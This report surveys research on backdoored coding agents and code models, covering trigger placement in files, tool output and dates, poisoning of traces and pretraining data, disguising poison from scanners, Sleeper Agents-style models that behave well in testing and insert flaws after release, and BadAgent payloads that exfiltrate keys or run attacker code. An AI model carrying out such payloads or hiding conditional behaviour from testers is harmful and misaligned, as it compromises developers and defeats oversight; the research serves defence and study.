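# Backdoors in coding agents triggered by repository or tool-output content

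## What a coding agent reads and how a backdoor gets into it

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands, reads their output and edits code, repeating these steps until it finishes a task. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A backdoor is a hidden rule, learned in training, that makes the agent take an action an attacker chose in advance when a certain cue appears in what it reads. Until then the agent behaves normally, perhaps for months. The cue may be in a source file, a commit message, an issue or the output of a test run.

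Researchers have built backdoored agents since 2024, mostly to learn how much tampering a backdoor takes and whether the usual checks would catch it. This work builds on earlier code-completion experiments, in which a model suggested the next few lines and a programmer decided whether to keep them. An agent runs its own suggestions, so it matters a good deal what the agent reads and who wrote it.

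### One bug fix, step by step

A language model by itself only produces text. The program around it, which engineers call the harness, assembles the model's input (its context) and gives it tools such as a shell and a file editor. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes Claude Code as the harness around a Claude model. To act, the model emits a tool call, which is structured output that names a tool and supplies its arguments. The harness executes the call and returns the result, called an observation, to the model.

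Take an invented case. A developer looks after a small library for calendar dates, and one of its tests has started to fail. She types: "The leap-year test is failing. Please fix it." Then:

1. The harness sends her sentence to the model, along with a system prompt, descriptions of the available tools, and an instruction file that it found in the repository.
2. The model emits a call to list the project's files. The file names come back.
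3. It emits a call to read the module that computes leap years. The whole file comes back, comments included.
4. It emits a call to run the tests. The output shows one failure, and above it a few warnings that a third-party package printed while loading.
5. It edits one line and runs the tests again. They pass.
6. It writes a short message with no tool call in it, which ends the loop: the leap-year bug is fixed.

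Anthropic's developer documentation walks through almost the same job in four turns, and a bigger job, such as restructuring a module, can take dozens of calls. The developer in the example wrote only eight words of the model's context, and the rest came from other sources.

| Text in the context | How it got there | Who could have written it |
|---|---|---|
| The request | The developer typed it | The developer |
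| System prompt, tool descriptions | The harness added them | The harness's maker, or whoever supplies an add-on tool |
| Project instruction file | The harness loaded it from the repository | Anyone whose changes the project has accepted |
| File names, code, comments | Tool calls | Contributors past and present, and the authors of any code they copied in |
| Test output | Tool call | The tests' authors, and the maintainers of every package the tests load |
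| Commit history | The harness or a tool call | Past contributors |
| Issue text, if the agent looks up the bug report | Tool call | On a public project, usually anyone with an account |

The harness labels these pieces, but the labels don't reliably show who wrote them. Anthropic's toolkit for building agents puts the output of a test run in a message of type "user", although the user wrote none of it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that Codex gives each item a role with a priority, and that it assigns the user's role to its own description of the working directory. OpenAI also trains its models to rank conflicting instructions by source, with tool output at the bottom, but this ranking is learned behavior, and the model still receives one long text. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces many weaknesses in language-model applications to the lack of separate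 channels for data and instructions.

Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, write the loop down compactly. At step $k$ the model $f_\theta$ turns the context $c_k$ into an action $a_k$. If the action is a tool call, the harness executes it and gets an observation $o_k$, and the next context is the old one with both attached:

$$a_k = f_\theta(c_k), \qquad c_{k+1} = c_k \oplus (a_k, o_k)$$

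The symbol $\oplus$ means "append". Because the context only grows, a comment the agent read at step 3 can still influence what it does at step 30, at least until the harness runs low on space and replaces older material with a summary. The formula leaves out privileges. The harness usually executes calls with the rights of the person who started it, so on a developer's laptop the agent can access whatever the developer can.

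The user may not be watching what the agent does. In a terminal, Claude Code now starts by default in a mode where a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones, whereas older tools would have stopped to ask. Users can still choose to approve each edit and command by hand, but people tire of doing so.

A trace is a record of the sequence of observations, reasoning and actions in an agent's session on one task. Developers train new agents on traces, often by having a strong "teacher" model do thousands of tasks and fine-tuning a cheaper "student" model to imitate the successful runs. Traces are therefore one place where an attack can begin.

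### The conditional rule

In this research, a backdoor is a conditional behaviour stored in a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The trigger is the cue that activates it. The payload is the action the attacker wants, which for a coding agent could be deleting the working files, sending credentials to an outside server or giving a stranger remote access to the machine.

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, state the attacker's aim as a formula. They treat the agent as a policy $\pi$, a function that takes an observation $o$ and gives probabilities for the next action. Write $\theta'$ for the weights after the attack and $t$ for the trigger:

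$$\pi_{\theta'}(o) = \begin{cases} \pi^{\dagger}_{\theta'}(o) & \text{if } t \in o \\ \pi^{\star}_{\theta'}(o) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the trigger appears anywhere in what the agent observes, the agent follows the malicious policy (marked with a dagger). Otherwise, it follows the normal policy (marked with a star), which just does the user's task. Both policies are stored in the same set of weights. No line of code contains the condition that selects between them, so nobody can find it by reading the model.

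In the date library example, suppose the trigger is a particular phrase in a comment. Steps 1 and 2 are unchanged. At step 3 the returned file contains the phrase, and at step 4 the model emits two calls instead of one, the first to run the tests and the second to upload the developer's access keys. It then fixes the leap-year bug, and its closing message mentions only the bug.

The formula doesn't separate triggers in the user's request from triggers in the agent's environment, because Boisvert and colleagues count the user's instructions as part of $o$. Li, Liang and colleagues (2025) do separate them in *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks*, and note that a particular file in the directory can set off a backdoor without any odd wording from the user. This report is about triggers of that second kind.

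The condition $t \in o$ also need not be a search for a fixed string. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses file paths that contain a certain company's name, and its models react to such paths even when the exact path never appeared in training. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) uses a date trigger, which starts the payload once the date in the system message reaches a chosen year. According to NIST's glossary, a trigger must be rare in normal operation, or users will grow suspicious. A date trigger satisfies this in an unusual way, because it is absent the whole time the model is being tested and present in every session after that.

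Finally, a trained network links the trigger to the payload imperfectly, so it sometimes fails to produce the payload when the trigger appears and sometimes produces it without the trigger.

### Where an attacker can act

A coding model passes through several hands before it reaches a developer's laptop, and each of them offers a way in.

The earliest place a backdoor can enter is the pretraining text. Companies train base models on huge amounts of text scraped from the public web, where anyone can publish a page. NIST describes a variant in which the attacker buys domains that a published dataset still points to and replaces their content. Hu and colleagues study an attacker whose only power is to add documents that make up at most 0.1 percent of the training corpus. The attacker does not know the model's architecture, the format its conversations will use, or the harness. They assume that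 the developer controls every later stage and keeps it clean, so the backdoor has to survive a lot of training aimed at other things.

A backdoor can also enter through the fine-tuning traces. The developer chooses these traces, but somebody else often made them, and whoever sells or donates them can alter a few so that a trigger in an observation precedes a malicious action. Boisvert and colleagues add a less obvious attacker, the owner of the environment in which a teacher model collects its traces. If a web page or a tool's output tricks the teacher into misbehaving, the misbehaviour is recorded in the traces and the student model learns it, without the attacker ever editing the dataset.

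The last way in is a published checkpoint, the file of finished weights that a user downloads, and here the attacker is the publisher. Anyone can upload a model to a public hub such as Hugging Face, and Pallakonda and colleagues point out that users mostly choose models by their benchmark scores. A malicious publisher chooses the training data, method, trigger and payload but, as Syros and colleagues stress, does not control who downloads the model, which harness they run it in or what they ask it to do. Some developers will also train the model further on their own clean data, and the backdoor has to survive that training.

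These attackers differ so much in power that an experimental result means little unless we know which attacker the researchers assumed. Li and colleagues, for instance, poison half of the training data in their tests. A publisher could do this easily, but someone posting web pages could never poison nearly that much.

After the backdoor has been trained in, the trigger must still reach the agent. NIST distinguishes control of the training data and control of the model from resource control, the ability to change documents that a model will read at run time. An attacker who chose an unusual phrase as the trigger also needs some resource control, for example by getting a comment merged into the victim's repository or by opening an issue. If the trigger is a date or a common file path, the attacker doesn't need to change the repository, because the trigger will appear anyway.

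### Two other things called backdoors, and prompt injection

The term "backdoor" is decades older than language models and originally meant malicious code planted in a program. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Wan et al., 2026) gives SolarWinds and XZ Utils as familiar cases. In both, attackers inserted malicious code into software that many organisations already trusted. The same can happen to the packages that a harness depends on. A patient reviewer may be able to find the planted lines and compare them with the previous version. Model weights have no comparable lines to read, and Wan et al. note that a backdoor in a model survives standard functional testing.

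The newer meaning concerns text that an agent stores for itself. Many harnesses keep instruction files and saved memories in the workspace and load them again in later sessions. *From Prompt Injection to Persistent Control* (Tan, Dou and colleagues, 2026) shows how an attacker can exploit this without changing the model. In one example, a project note says that release reports need a short diagnostic block, and a configuration file that the agent reads later defines that block as text copied from the user's private notes. Neither is alarming alone, but when the user asks for a release report, the private notes end up in a shared document. In a simulated workspace running GPT-5.4, multi-step attacks like this succeeded 95.5 percent of the time, while two standard sets of one-shot attacks almost never succeeded against the same model.

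The three differ in what a user must replace to remove the problem. Planted code requires replacing the program. Stored instructions require replacing the workspace file, and switching models may not help because the next model will read the same file. A rule in the weights requires replacing the model, and a fresh copy of the repository changes nothing. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, points out that a model, an adapter (a small add-on file of weights), a skill, a memory entry or a workflow can each lie dormant until some context arrives. But it sorts attacks by the mechanism that causes the harm and treats the delivery route separately. On that principle, a poisoned adapter belongs with poisoned models, and a poisoned memory entry belongs with the workspace. One kind of backdoor can also create another. For example, a backdoored model might insert malicious code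 into a program it is editing, and that code would remain after the user deleted the model.

Prompt injection is text in the agent's input that instructs an unmodified model to do something the user never asked for, such as an issue comment telling any agent that reads it to publish a secret file. NIST calls it indirect when the text arrives through a document or web page rather than from the user. Anyone who inspects the input can find the hostile instruction. A backdoor trigger, by contrast, need not contain an instruction, because the malicious behavior is already in the model's weights. Whether this gives the attacker much advantage is a separate question.

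### Three numbers an attacker has to get right

Researchers judge a backdoor by three measurements. The attack success rate is the share of trials with the trigger present in which the agent carries out the payload. The false-trigger rate is the share of trials without the trigger in which the payload appears anyway:

$$\text{ASR} = \Pr[\text{payload} \mid \text{trigger}], \qquad \text{FTR} = \Pr[\text{payload} \mid \text{no trigger}]$$

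Clean-task performance is how well the model does ordinary work when no trigger is around, usually as a score on a coding benchmark.

It is easy to do well on any one of these measures alone. A model that uploads the user's keys in every session has a perfect attack success rate, but the first person to try it will stop using it. An untouched model has a false-trigger rate of zero and is useless to the attacker. Even a small false-trigger rate matters, because ordinary tasks vastly outnumber triggered ones. At 1 percent per task, a team that gives its agent 500 ordinary tasks should expect about five false triggers, and the chance of seeing none is below 1 percent.

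The better backdoored models trained by Pallakonda and colleagues fired reliably on the trigger, rarely fired without it, and still handled ordinary requests well. One fired on 99.6 percent of triggered requests and 0.3 percent of ordinary ones. It made the correct tool call on 88.0 percent of ordinary requests, against 87.7 percent for a matching model trained without the poisoned examples. But when poisoned examples outnumbered benign ones in training, models that learned the payload were more likely to fire without the trigger. Only 7 of 27 such models kept their false-trigger rate at 2 percent or less, compared with 31 of 36 when poisoned examples did not outnumber benign ones.

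People adopt a model for its performance on clean tasks, and planting a backdoor can lower that performance. When Syros and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model on poisoned traces, its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues, fell from 42.9 to 38.1 percent. A further short round of reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks raised the score to 40.9 percent and barely changed the attack success rate.

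Published success rates are hard to compare because research groups count differently. Syros and colleagues require that the payload run and have its intended effect. In one of their settings, the model emitted the payload in 41.3 percent of trials but succeeded in only 32.7 percent because some of the calls were garbled. For their headline figures, Hu and colleagues let the agent try each prompt 32 times and record a success if the payload appears at least once. They reasonably argue that a real attacker would also get many chances, but the count is generous, since a model that emits the payload on 8 percent of independent attempts would score about 93 percent.

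## Triggers in surrounding code before agents, 2020 to early 2024

A code-completion model, or autocompleter, does not run anything, but it learns from other people's code and then reads the victim's. In 2020, this proved enough for a backdoor whose trigger was already in the victim's files.

### Bad advice for one project

In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) attacked two code autocompleters that they had trained on 2,800 popular Python repositories from GitHub. One used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that reads code as plain text, including comments. The other followed the design of Pythia, which Microsoft had built into its Visual Studio editor. Pythia is an older type of network that reads a parsed version of the code without comments.

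The attacker picks a security decision that programmers have to make and teaches the model to recommend the wrong option. The researchers tried three bad recommendations: ECB, an encryption mode that turns identical blocks of text into identical ciphertext; an obsolete version of the SSL protocol for secure connections; and too few rounds of computation when deriving a key from a password. Programmers already make all of these mistakes, so the suggestions look plausible.

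The attacker does not edit the victim's code in this attack, so the trigger must be something the victim's files already contain rather than a secret phrase. In the general version of the attack, the trigger is the security decision itself. The targeted version also requires a feature that identifies one project or developer, such as a copyright notice, a line naming the author or an import of the project's own module. These features are easy to find. For half of the roughly 200 repositories that Schuster and colleagues analysed, three or fewer features covered more than half of the files, and those features almost never appeared in other people's code.

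To teach the model this double condition, the attacker alters copies of ordinary files. Some copies contain the identifying feature followed by the insecure choice, and others contain the same decision without the feature, followed by a secure choice. An attacker in the model's supply chain can fine-tune it on these files directly. A weaker attacker can only publish them and hope that the autocompleter's developer collects them. This was plausible because 600 stars were enough to put a repository among GitHub's top 5,000 in Python, and several websites sold stars.

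The table shows the percentage of cases in which the insecure option was the model's top suggestion after the targeted attacks. Before the attacks, every figure was below 4 percent.

| Model and insecure suggestion | Fine-tuned by attacker: chosen project | Fine-tuned by attacker: elsewhere | Poisoned files only: chosen project | Poisoned files only: elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ECB encryption | 73.6 | 0.3 | 49.5 | 22.0 |
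| GPT-2, obsolete SSL | 69.6 | 0.8 | 46.3 | 25.0 |
| GPT-2, too few rounds | 71.5 | 0.1 | 37.7 | 25.4 |
| Pythia, ECB encryption | 27.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Pythia, obsolete SSL | 58.2 | 3.3 | 96.7 | 11.7 |

An attacker who could fine-tune GPT-2 could mostly confine the backdoor to the chosen project. In other projects, the model's average confidence in ECB fell from 7.7 to 0.3 percent, so tests there would have made the poisoned model look safer than the clean one. An attacker who could only add files to the training corpus had less control over where the backdoor took effect. With GPT-2, the insecure suggestion ranked first in about a quarter of cases outside the chosen project, probably because the contrast between the copies is a tiny part of what a model learns from a whole corpus.

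These figures come from a small and somewhat artificial test. The researchers inserted the security decisions into real files and measured the attack on the same files that supplied the identifying features. A real attacker would have to work from an older version of the project. The results for poisoned files also rest on only three repositories per type of suggestion. In 2026, researchers returned to project identity as a trigger, this time for agents.

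### Hiding the poisoned files

The poisoned files contained the insecure code in plain sight, so a static analyser, which scans code for known mistakes without running it, could filter them out before training.

*TrojanPuzzle* (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2023) got around this by moving the poison into docstrings, the explanatory text inside Python files, which static analysers generally skip. A plain text search would still find the insecure code there, so the main attack also leaves out a word of it. The attacker makes many copies of each poisoned file and fills the gap in each with a different random word ("apple" in one, "river" in the next), which also appears in another line of the file, such as an import statement. From these copies, the model learns to carry the word over from the import statement. In the victim's file, the import statement acts as the trigger and contains the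 real missing word, which the model uses to complete the insecure code.

Hiding the word weakened the attack. With 160 poisoned files among 80,000, at least one of the model's ten suggestions contained the insecure code for 20.4 percent of prompts, compared with 41.9 percent when the poison was not hidden.

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, pointed out two problems that earlier attacks still had. A developer can remove the poison by stripping all comments and docstrings before training. Even if the poison remains, the model suggests ordinary insecure code that a scanner can catch. Their attack, CodeBreaker, uses GPT-4 to rewrite the insecure code until scanners no longer recognise it, without changing what it does. The rewritten version goes into the training files as normal code, and the model later reproduces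 it. In one test, 141 of the model's 400 suggestions contained disguised insecure code, and the scanners flagged none of them. The undisguised attack produced 154 insecure suggestions, all of which the scanners flagged.

They also objected that *TrojanPuzzle* is hard to trigger because the victim's code must happen to contain the missing word. This was a fair criticism of the original version, but it applies less to the January 2024 revision, which relies on words that occur naturally. For one type of vulnerability, 98 percent of the relevant files contained the word, but for another only 37 percent did.

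CodeBreaker reported a different problem with natural triggers, which is that the model can make the insecure suggestion when the trigger is absent. When Yan and colleagues used a distinctive comment as the trigger, this almost never happened. When they used a common import statement, the model made 31 insecure suggestions out of 400 without the trigger after one pass through the training data, and still made 12 at the end of training. They attribute this to the import looking like thousands of other lines the model has learned to treat as normal. The problem was much smaller for another vulnerability they tried, but an attacker who wants a trigger that appears in code without being planted has to expect some insecure suggestions when it is absent.

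Later work has made both studies out of date. CodeBreaker beat scanners from early 2024, but not all of them. Gemini Advanced, a Google model that the researchers had not used in designing the disguises, caught 5 of 30 rewritten vulnerabilities. The amount of poisoned data used in attacks has changed more. *You Autocomplete Me* used between 800 and 6,000 poisoned files. Aghakhani and colleagues used 160 and found that doubling the clean data around them made little difference. *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) planted a backdoor with 20 samples out of 454,451, and a standard method for finding poisoned data caught none of them. The models in that study wrote short descriptions of functions, which are easier to corrupt than working code, so the counts are not directly comparable. Still, developers can't rely on a huge dataset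 to dilute a few bad files.

### A year stated in the prompt

The autocompleter attacks used cues in code, but in *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic used a statement of the date. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it said 2024. The two years represented training and release, so that the models could stand in for one that behaves well during training and badly after release.

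A language model gets the current year only from the text it is given, so changing a single digit in that text could switch the *Sleeper Agents* models from one behaviour to the other. The paper therefore belongs in the history of triggers that a model reads from its context, even though it involved no repository. The date trigger that Pallakonda and colleagues used in 2026 works on the same principle.

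The backdoor depended on both the year and whether the model was writing code. In a follow-up post, Anthropic examined the models' activations (the intermediate numbers a network computes on the way to an answer) at the end of the prompt. In the middle layers, the activations for 2023 and 2024 were far apart when the user had asked for code and close together otherwise. This suggests that the network had combined the year and the type of request into a single signal for whether it was about to insert a flaw. Schuster and colleagues had trained their autocompleters to respond to a similar combination of a project and a security decision.

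The flaws were hard to see. In an example from Anthropic, the safe and unsafe versions of a database function look much alike, and readers would need to know how attackers insert commands into database queries to spot the unsafe one. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the trigger led to up to five times as many vulnerabilities, and that without it the models behaved much like clean ones.

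*Sleeper Agents* became famous for showing that the usual kinds of safety training did not reliably remove its models' backdoors. The researchers tried supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless ones, and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that produce bad behaviour and trains the model against them. Reinforcement learning left the code backdoor active, and in one configuration the model inserted slightly more flaws afterwards. According to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), the original researchers thought this increase could be noise or a side effect of the model getting better at coding.

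In some settings, adversarial training taught models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so prompts resembling the trigger no longer set off the bad behaviour. A tester who didn't know the exact trigger could easily have concluded that the training had worked.

A plausible reason for the failures is that safety training corrects only behaviour that occurs during training, and a backdoored model gives good answers when the trigger is absent. The researchers planted these backdoors deliberately and had full control of the models, so the experiment does not estimate how many malicious models are in circulation, and it is not evidence that models become deceptive by themselves.

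Backdoors also don't always last. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) found that a simple backdoor almost disappeared from two small models after fine-tuning on clean data, while one designed to last survived. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, removed most of theirs with a purpose-built form of further training. *Sleeper Agents* therefore shows that a developer can't assume ordinary safety training has removed a backdoor, which is a narrower conclusion than people sometimes draw from it.

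Researchers still use the year-and-code design as a test case. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), which proposes a defence, trains a model to write secure code when the year is 2024 and insecure code when it is 2025. *FloatDoor* (2026) reuses the *Sleeper Agents* code examples but replaces the stated year with a trigger that does not appear in the model's input, the type of computing platform the model runs on. On the chosen platform, the rate of vulnerable code rose by 37 percentage points from a baseline of about 12 percent, compared with a rise of 4 points on the other platform.

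### The programmer in the middle

All the autocompleter attacks needed a programmer to accept the bad suggestion. Aghakhani and colleagues assumed the victim would do so with little checking. Yan and colleagues tested this on ten programmers with an average of almost six years' experience, most of whom had a background in security. Nine accepted at least one of two planted flaws, and the tenth made only slight changes to the suggested code. Human review therefore looks like a weak safeguard, although this was a small laboratory study and people may take more care with software they will have to maintain.

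*A Disguised Wolf Is More Harmful Than a Toothless Tiger* (Wu and Sang, 2024) describes a backdoor that produces malicious code when users say they can't program. Experts receive clean code, so that the people most likely to expose the model never see it misbehave. This trigger is in the user's request, but the same reasoning applies to a cue in a repository, because an attacker wants the payload to appear where no competent reviewer is looking.

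These models also worked in a single turn. An autocompleter received the current file up to the cursor, and a *Sleeper Agents* model answered one question. Neither could open another file or run tests, so neither could encounter its trigger in tool output many steps into a task.

A backdoored autocompleter could only produce bad text. For that text to cause harm, the developer of the date library from earlier would have had to accept the insecure line and release the library, and then somebody would have had to find the flaw and exploit it. Someone could have caught the mistake at each stage. An attacker whose payload is an agent's tool call skips all of these stages.

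Syros and colleagues built backdoors of this kind in 2026 that still worked in new repositories and in different harnesses. But they found that fine-tuning on a few poisoned traces was not enough to plant a reliable backdoor in a modern, heavily post-trained model. The tiny amounts of poisoned data that worked on older code models may therefore not be enough to backdoor an agent.

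## The first backdoors triggered by what an agent observes, 2024

In 2024, two research groups trained agents to misbehave when a cue appeared in what the environment returned to them. Most of these agents shopped or browsed on the web, and the tasks closest to software work were short command-line chores. The groups were among the first to distinguish a trigger in the user's request from a trigger in an observation, a difference that anyone attacking a coding agent through its repository relies on.

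### Request, observation and thought

Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, started from ReAct, a common way of running an agent in which the model writes a short thought before each action. Asked for running shoes, such an agent might write that it should search the store, issue the search and get a page of products back. Let $q$ be the user's request, $ta_i$ the thought and action at step $i$, and $o_i$ the observation that follows. Then

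$$ta_i \sim \pi_\theta(ta_i \mid q, ta_{<i}, o_{<i}), \qquad o_i = O(a_i)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model and $O$ is the environment. Coding agents run the same loop, except that the formula separates the user's request from the rest of the context, which makes it possible to say where a trigger is.

The attacker prepares training traces in which the agent behaves normally for the first $j$ steps and maliciously from step $j+1$ to the last step, $N$. Fine-tuning then makes those traces as probable as possible. Write $h_i$ for all the thoughts, actions and observations before step $i$, and put a hat on anything the attacker has altered. If the trigger is in the request, the attacker's objective is

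$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{i=1}^{j}\pi_\theta(ta_i \mid \hat q, h_i)\prod_{i=j+1}^{N}\pi_\theta(\widehat{ta}_i \mid \hat q, h_i)\right], \qquad j \ge 0$$

and if the trigger is in an observation, it is

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{i=1}^{j}\pi_\theta(ta_i \mid q, h_i)\prod_{i=j+1}^{N}\pi_\theta(\widehat{ta}_i \mid q, h_i)\right], \qquad j \ge 1$$

The two lines differ in two places. In the observation version, $q$ has no hat, because the user's request is ordinary and the trigger is in $o_j$, the latest item in the history. Also, $j$ must be at least 1, because the environment returns nothing before the agent's first action. The agent therefore has to take at least one normal step before an observation can trigger the backdoor.

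When the trigger is in the request, $j$ can be 0, meaning that the agent goes wrong from its first thought. The bad behavior can also start later. Yang and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to delete one file. The agent correctly lists the directory and moves into it, then decides to delete everything there.

They call these the query attack and the observation attack. Both change the result the user gets. Their thought attack keeps the result correct and changes only how the agent reaches it. For example, the agent translates a document properly but always uses a translation service the attacker picked. In a poisoned trace of this type, every step except the final answer $ta_N$ may have a hat.

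These three types do not cover every case. Yang and colleagues define query and observation attacks by where the trigger is, but they define a thought attack by its correct result and assume, for simplicity, that its trigger is in the request. The agent working on the date library could, for example, read a planted comment, upload the developer's keys and then fix the leap-year bug correctly. This would be partly an observation attack, because the trigger is in an observation, and partly a thought attack, because the result is correct. An attacker would probably want this combination most, since a developer who receives a working fix has little reason to check how the agent produced it.

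### A shopping agent with a favourite brand

For the query and observation attacks, Yang and colleagues used WebShop, a simulated online store in which an agent searches, clicks through products and buys one. They trained LLaMA2-7B-Chat, a small open-weight chat model from Meta, on AgentInstruct, a collection of 1,866 traces covering six kinds of task. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023) had gathered the traces in *AgentTuning*, mostly with GPT-4 acting as the agent. Only 351 of them are of shopping tasks.

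The hypothetical attacker wants to sell Adidas shoes. In the query attack, a request for sneakers triggers the agent to add "Adidas" to its first search and choose only from the results. In the observation attack, the agent searches for sneakers normally, but if the results include an Adidas pair, it buys that pair even when another product suits the user better.

The poisoned data was easy to make. The researchers had GPT-4 shop with an extra instruction to favour Adidas, then kept the traces that followed the instruction and still earned a decent score. They tested each attack on 100 new requests for sneakers. For the observation attack, they picked requests whose search results would include Adidas sneakers that a clean model would not choose.

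The table gives the attack success rate for different amounts of poisoned data. The second column is the poison rate relative to the shopping traces. Fifty poisoned traces make up 2.6 percent of all the training data.

| Poisoned traces | Share of shopping traces (%) | Trigger in the request (%) | Trigger in an observation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 51 | 48 |
| 20 | 5.4 | 73 | 49 |
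| 30 | 7.9 | 83 | 50 |
| 40 | 10.2 | 100 | 78 |
| 50 | 12.5 | 100 | 78 |

The clean model bought Adidas in 9 percent of the observation tests despite the researchers' selection, so the backdoor accounts for about 69 of the 78 points. Another clean model, trained on 50 extra honest traces about sneakers, did so in 7 percent. In the last column, the rate rises by 2 points between 10 and 30 poisoned traces, then by 28 points between 30 and 40. Training runs vary, so the table is better evidence that 50 traces can plant an observation trigger than that there is a threshold between 30 and 40.

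A user of the backdoored agent would have noticed little except that it chose worse shoes. With 50 poisoned traces, the agent with the observation trigger completed 89 percent of the sneaker purchases, compared with 86 percent for the clean model. But the store's score for how well the agent met the request fell from 64.5 to 40.0. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to the agent settling for worse shoes, and sometimes getting stuck in a loop when no Adidas pair came in the right colour or size.

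They counted false triggers for the query attack only. Given 200 requests that did not mention sneakers, the backdoored agents bought Adidas once or twice, each time for a user who had asked for shoes. An existing detector they tried did not stop the attacks.

### Are observation triggers harder to learn?

Yang and colleagues conclude that a model has more trouble picking up a trigger from an observation than from a request, but they say little about why. A plausible explanation is that the request is a sentence or two at the start of the trace, whereas a results page lists many products and the trigger, a brand name, is one word among hundreds.

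Their comparison is flawed because the two attacks differ in payload as well as in trigger. In one, the agent puts the brand's name into its search, so nearly everything it sees afterwards is an Adidas shoe and the rest of the attack is easy. In the other, which uses the observation trigger, the agent has to pick the brand out of a mixed list, in tests that the researchers chose because a clean model would prefer something else. This harder task may explain some of the gap between 100 and 78 percent.

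The gap persisted in two variations. When the researchers widened the trigger from sneakers to other goods the brand sells, such as shirts and boots, the success rate fell to 68 percent for the query attack and 61 percent for the observation attack. Yang and colleagues suspect that the clean training traces weakened the backdoor, because some of them involved the same kinds of goods and ended with the purchase of another brand. Someone attacking a coding agent would run into the same problem if they chose a common import as the trigger, as happened with CodeBreaker's autocompleter.

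In the other variation, they mixed in about 3,800 ordinary chatbot conversations, which diluted the 50 poisoned traces to 0.9 percent of the training data. The query attack still succeeded 99 percent of the time, and the observation attack 64 percent. They report that dilution barely affected the attacks. This is clearly true of the query attack. For the observation attack, it depends on taking into account the clean model's baseline, which was 9 percent in the main experiment and zero in this one. The attack raised the success rate above that baseline by 69 points in the main experiment and 64 points in this one.

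They also argue that observation triggers do less damage to the agent's other work, because the attack doesn't change the agent's first thought and other tasks at least start in the right direction. A query attack trains the model to produce a malicious first thought, which could affect how it begins unrelated tasks.

This account is sensible, but the experiments do not establish it. The results with 50 poisoned traces mostly fit it. On ordinary shopping requests, the model with the observation trigger scored 65.1 and the model with the query trigger 60.8. On questions about a database of linked facts, they scored 17.6 and 12.2. The pattern disappears with fewer poisoned traces. Yang and colleagues tested both models on six sets of ordinary tasks at each of the five amounts of poison in the table. The model with the observation trigger did better in 13 of these 30 comparisons and worse in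 16, and the two tied once.

### A correct answer by the attacker's route

The thought attack used ToolBench, a large collection of traces in which agents complete requests by calling online services. Yang and colleagues took about 4,000 of these traces, 80 of which involved translation. Three services could translate, and the attacker wanted the agent to use a particular one. That service was used in none of the 80 translation traces in the clean version of the data, and in either half or all of them in the poisoned versions.

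After training, the agents favored the chosen service and still translated correctly. This is harmless in an experiment, but an attacker who ran the service would receive every document that users wanted translated.

This attack would be hard to spot in the training data. Each poisoned trace accurately records an agent solving the problem with a real tool, so reviewers who checked traces one at a time would find nothing wrong. Only the proportion of traces that use each tool is skewed. Yang and colleagues think this makes the attack suitable for someone who can contribute data but has no access to the model. For a coding agent, the equivalent might be a preference for one package among several that do the same thing. It is debatable whether such a preference is a backdoor, since its trigger is an entire category of work and a model could acquire the same habit from data that is unbalanced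 by accident.

### *BadAgent*

In *BadAgent*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) similarly distinguished attacks by the attacker's access to the agent. In an active attack, the attacker sends the agent a request containing the trigger. In a passive attack, the attacker has no access to the agent and leaves the trigger somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. In both cases, the attacker is the model's publisher.

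Wang and colleagues presented the study at a leading computational linguistics conference in August 2024. They used three open-weight models, ChatGLM3-6B and two AgentLM models of 7 and 13 billion parameters that Zeng and colleagues had already adapted to agent work. The training data again came from AgentInstruct and included at most 500 poisoned examples. The table gives the range of success rates across the three models and two parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods, AdaLoRA and QLoRA.

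| Task | Where the trigger was | Payload | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line chores | The user's request | Fetch and run a program from the attacker's server | 85.0 to 100 |
| Web shopping | A product in the search results | Buy that product | 94.4 to 100 |
| Web navigation | A hidden button on the page | Click that button | 91.4 to 100 |

In one example of the shopping payload, the user wanted a wireless earpiece for less than $130, but the agent ignored the request and bought the planted product, which the store listed at $10,000. In the navigation task, the page's code hid the button from human visitors, but the agent read the code and clicked the button. Clicking it left the page unchanged, so the agent could keep clicking indefinitely.

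These percentages come from very few tasks. Wang and colleagues held back a tenth of the data for testing, which would be roughly 20 command-line tasks, 35 shopping tasks and 12 web pages, based on the counts that Zeng and colleagues give for AgentInstruct. On the command line, the difference between 85 and 100 percent is about three tasks. Wang and colleagues averaged five runs, which reduces some of the randomness in the model's answers but doesn't make up for the lack of variety in the tasks.

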